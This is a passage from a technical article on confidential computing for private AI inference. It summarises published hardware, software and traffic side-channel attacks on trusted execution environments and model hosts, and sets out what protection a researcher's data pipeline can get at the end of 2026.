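Like Omega, AgenTEE excludes physical and side-channel attacks from its threat model. This seems harder to accept on a personal device, because a company that puts its model on someone's phone gives the owner all the time and privacy a physical attack requires. A cloud customer can at least hope that the host guards its data centre.

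### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

Two projects from 2025 showed that a physical attack on a server can be cheap. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit board, costing about $50, that fits between the processor and a memory module. The board behaves normally while the machine starts and the processor checks its memory. The attacker then flips a switch that makes the board redirect some memory addresses to others, so the attacker can capture encrypted data and put it back later or elsewhere. The processor decrypts the data without detecting that it is misplaced or out of date. This let the team read and write data protected by Intel's SGX, and tamper with a virtual machine on AMD's SEV-SNP that still passed attestation. The board works only with the older DDR4 memory.

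*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) attacks newer servers with DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. It only reads memory traffic and does not alter it. The processor always encrypts the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, so repeated patterns reveal information, as matching tags do in the researcher's encrypted database. The team used these patterns to recover the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. Someone with a stolen key can forge a report for a machine that has no protection. The team also attacked AMD's SEV-SNP and used forged reports to undermine Nvidia's confidential graphics processors, which rely on the server's main processor.

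Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop attackers with physical access to the memory. Nvidia said that physical security measures reduce the risk. Those answers are reasonable when the intruder comes in over the network, as most did in these incidents. They are less satisfactory for a customer who bought the service to avoid having to trust the host, because the host's staff can open the machine.

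The researcher would like proof that her machine is in a well-guarded data centre, but an attestation identifies the chip but not its location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestations contained no real endorsement by Google as the operator, for either the AMD or the Intel technology. The same article describes "Proof of Cloud", which relies on witnesses to link a protected machine to a cloud operator.

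### Flaws in the software around the chip

The break-ins that companies reported in 2026 didn't require anyone to physically open a server. The model host NEAR AI runs open-weight models in trusted execution environments. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the program that ran the models, and could have observed requests on one server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The company points out that confidential computing doesn't protect against flaws in the software inside the environment.

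*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two flaws. SGLang had a control route that could turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR AI had never set the password meant to protect it. NEAR AI's own proxy also let outside requests reach the control routes. Since August, reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had publicly noted that these routes had no password, but they missed the two steps that the attacker used. A client could have checked the attestation correctly and still only confirmed that the server was running this flawed software.

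The cloud host Phala had an earlier incident in June. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that people could change the settings of other customers' protected machines because its web interface didn't check who owned them. An attacker replaced the start-up scripts of roughly 100 machines with one that sent out their decrypted secrets. The hardware and the attestation system worked throughout. The attack ran for about a day, until a customer noticed something odd.

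#### Phala's disclosure of November 2026

Phala's November disclosure concerns a server that handled requests sent through OpenRouter to DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*, an attacker compromised the server on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November, and obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines. IT之家 gives the same dates, but both rely on BleepingComputer's account.

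Phala's product page, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), advertised the model as running in a trusted execution environment, with attestation and signed receipts. But Miller, citing Phala's detailed report, says the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The attacker also needed to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. Miller believes the hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

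The disclosure shows that requests to a service sold as protected reached a compromised server. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone defeated the encryption of a correctly protected machine, and ENTER.CO does not report how many prompts the attacker read. A customer who checked the attestation before sending each prompt might have noticed the bypass. But for most of Phala's traffic, the customer's encrypted connection ended at OpenRouter, so OpenRouter would have had to check on the customer's behalf.

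### What a researcher can use at the end of 2026

For model calls, Miller names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as providers that advertise this protection. The market is still small. Before its removal, Phala handled 40 to 75 billion tokens a day for OpenRouter, at most 0.3% of the roughly 25 trillion that OpenRouter processes. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a confidential version of Model Vault, a service in which the developer Cohere gives each business customer a separate copy of the model. Cohere plans to publish the software so that outside auditors can check it. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published papers on the idea.

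*Is private inference real yet?* is a public registry that rechecks providers' attestations every day. In May, it rated NEAR AI at "Stage 1" when customers used a suitable client, partly because the company publicly recorded its software changes. The break-in through SGLang happened six months later. A public record makes flaws easier to find, but someone still has to look for them. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 audit of a component that NEAR AI and Phala share.

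A reseller can weaken the protection too. Venice passes encrypted prompts to protected machines at other companies. Miller reports that the researcher KTibow found that the key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrote the field containing the key on every request, so an insider or intruder at Venice could have inserted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this.

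| Part of the pipeline | What she could use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | A provider with attested model servers, called directly | Mostly open-weight models, and her client has to do the checking |
| Database | Postgres on a rented confidential virtual machine | She loses the hosted service and has to manage updates and backups |
| Notebook | Jupyter on a confidential virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 | Higher cost, and she has to secure the server |

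Microsoft also sells a version of its SQL database that decrypts chosen columns only inside a protected area, where it can search and compare them. That would solve the search problem that client-side encryption creates, but the researcher would have to move her data out of Postgres. For notebooks, Microsoft and Google both rent out confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, but a standard Colab runtime gives her no attestation to check.

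For one study with 300 participants, she could score the responses on her laptop and send only invented data to Colab. A confidential machine makes more sense when the data are sensitive and the model is too large for any computer she controls.

### What the host and the network still see

Even if a machine is perfectly protected, its host can see when messages arrive, how large they are and where they go. Encryption hides the words in a message but barely changes its length. Many model hosts send a reply a few words at a time, so someone watching the connection sees a sequence of sizes and pauses that depends on the text.

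*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), by two Microsoft researchers, measured how much this reveals. They recorded the sizes and timing of encrypted replies from 28 models and trained a program to distinguish questions about a chosen topic, such as money laundering, from ordinary ones. They estimated that, with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the topic, the program would identify 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic for many of the models, with no false alarms.

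The attack recognises only topics the observer has prepared for, and it doesn't recover the text. Identifying the topic would be enough to expose a dissident, but probably not the details of an unpublished idea. Several providers responded by adding random padding to their replies or taking similar steps. In McDonald and Bar Or's tests, each remedy made the attack less accurate but none stopped it. The researcher can ask the host to send each reply in one piece, so an observer sees only its total size and the time it took.

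Calls to outside services can reveal more than sizes do. If an agent in a protected machine searches the web for earlier work on her idea, the search engine receives her search terms in readable form, while the host sees only that the machine contacted a search engine. Similarly, the host would see that her scoring program had fetched about 600 kilobytes from a database, and the database company would see exactly which rows it requested.

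### Keys that someone has already copied from the laptop

Even if the researcher uses all of this correctly, the October LiteLLM malware could still expose the responses if it runs on her laptop. The laptop holds the database key, and it also holds the data key because it has to send that key to the protected machine after each successful check. An attacker who copies both keys can download the encrypted responses and decrypt them on any computer. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because it controls only whether her laptop releases the key.

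In the first section's notation, the encrypted rows are in O(database key), and the data key makes them readable. A protected machine removes the responses from the host's exposed set but not from the laptop's. Malware that stays on the laptop could also make the program that checks attestations accept any measurement, and she would then send future keys to a machine the attacker chose.

She could keep the data key off the laptop by storing it in a separate key service that releases it only to a machine with the right measurement. The participants' browsers would encrypt their answers before sending them, so the laptop would never hold readable responses. But she would have to register the right measurement with the key service and update it whenever she corrects her scoring script. If a login saved on the laptop allows that change, an attacker can approve a program that prints all 300 responses,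 and the key service will release the key to it. To prevent this, she would have to approve each new measurement from another device, after checking there that it belongs to the script she wrote.
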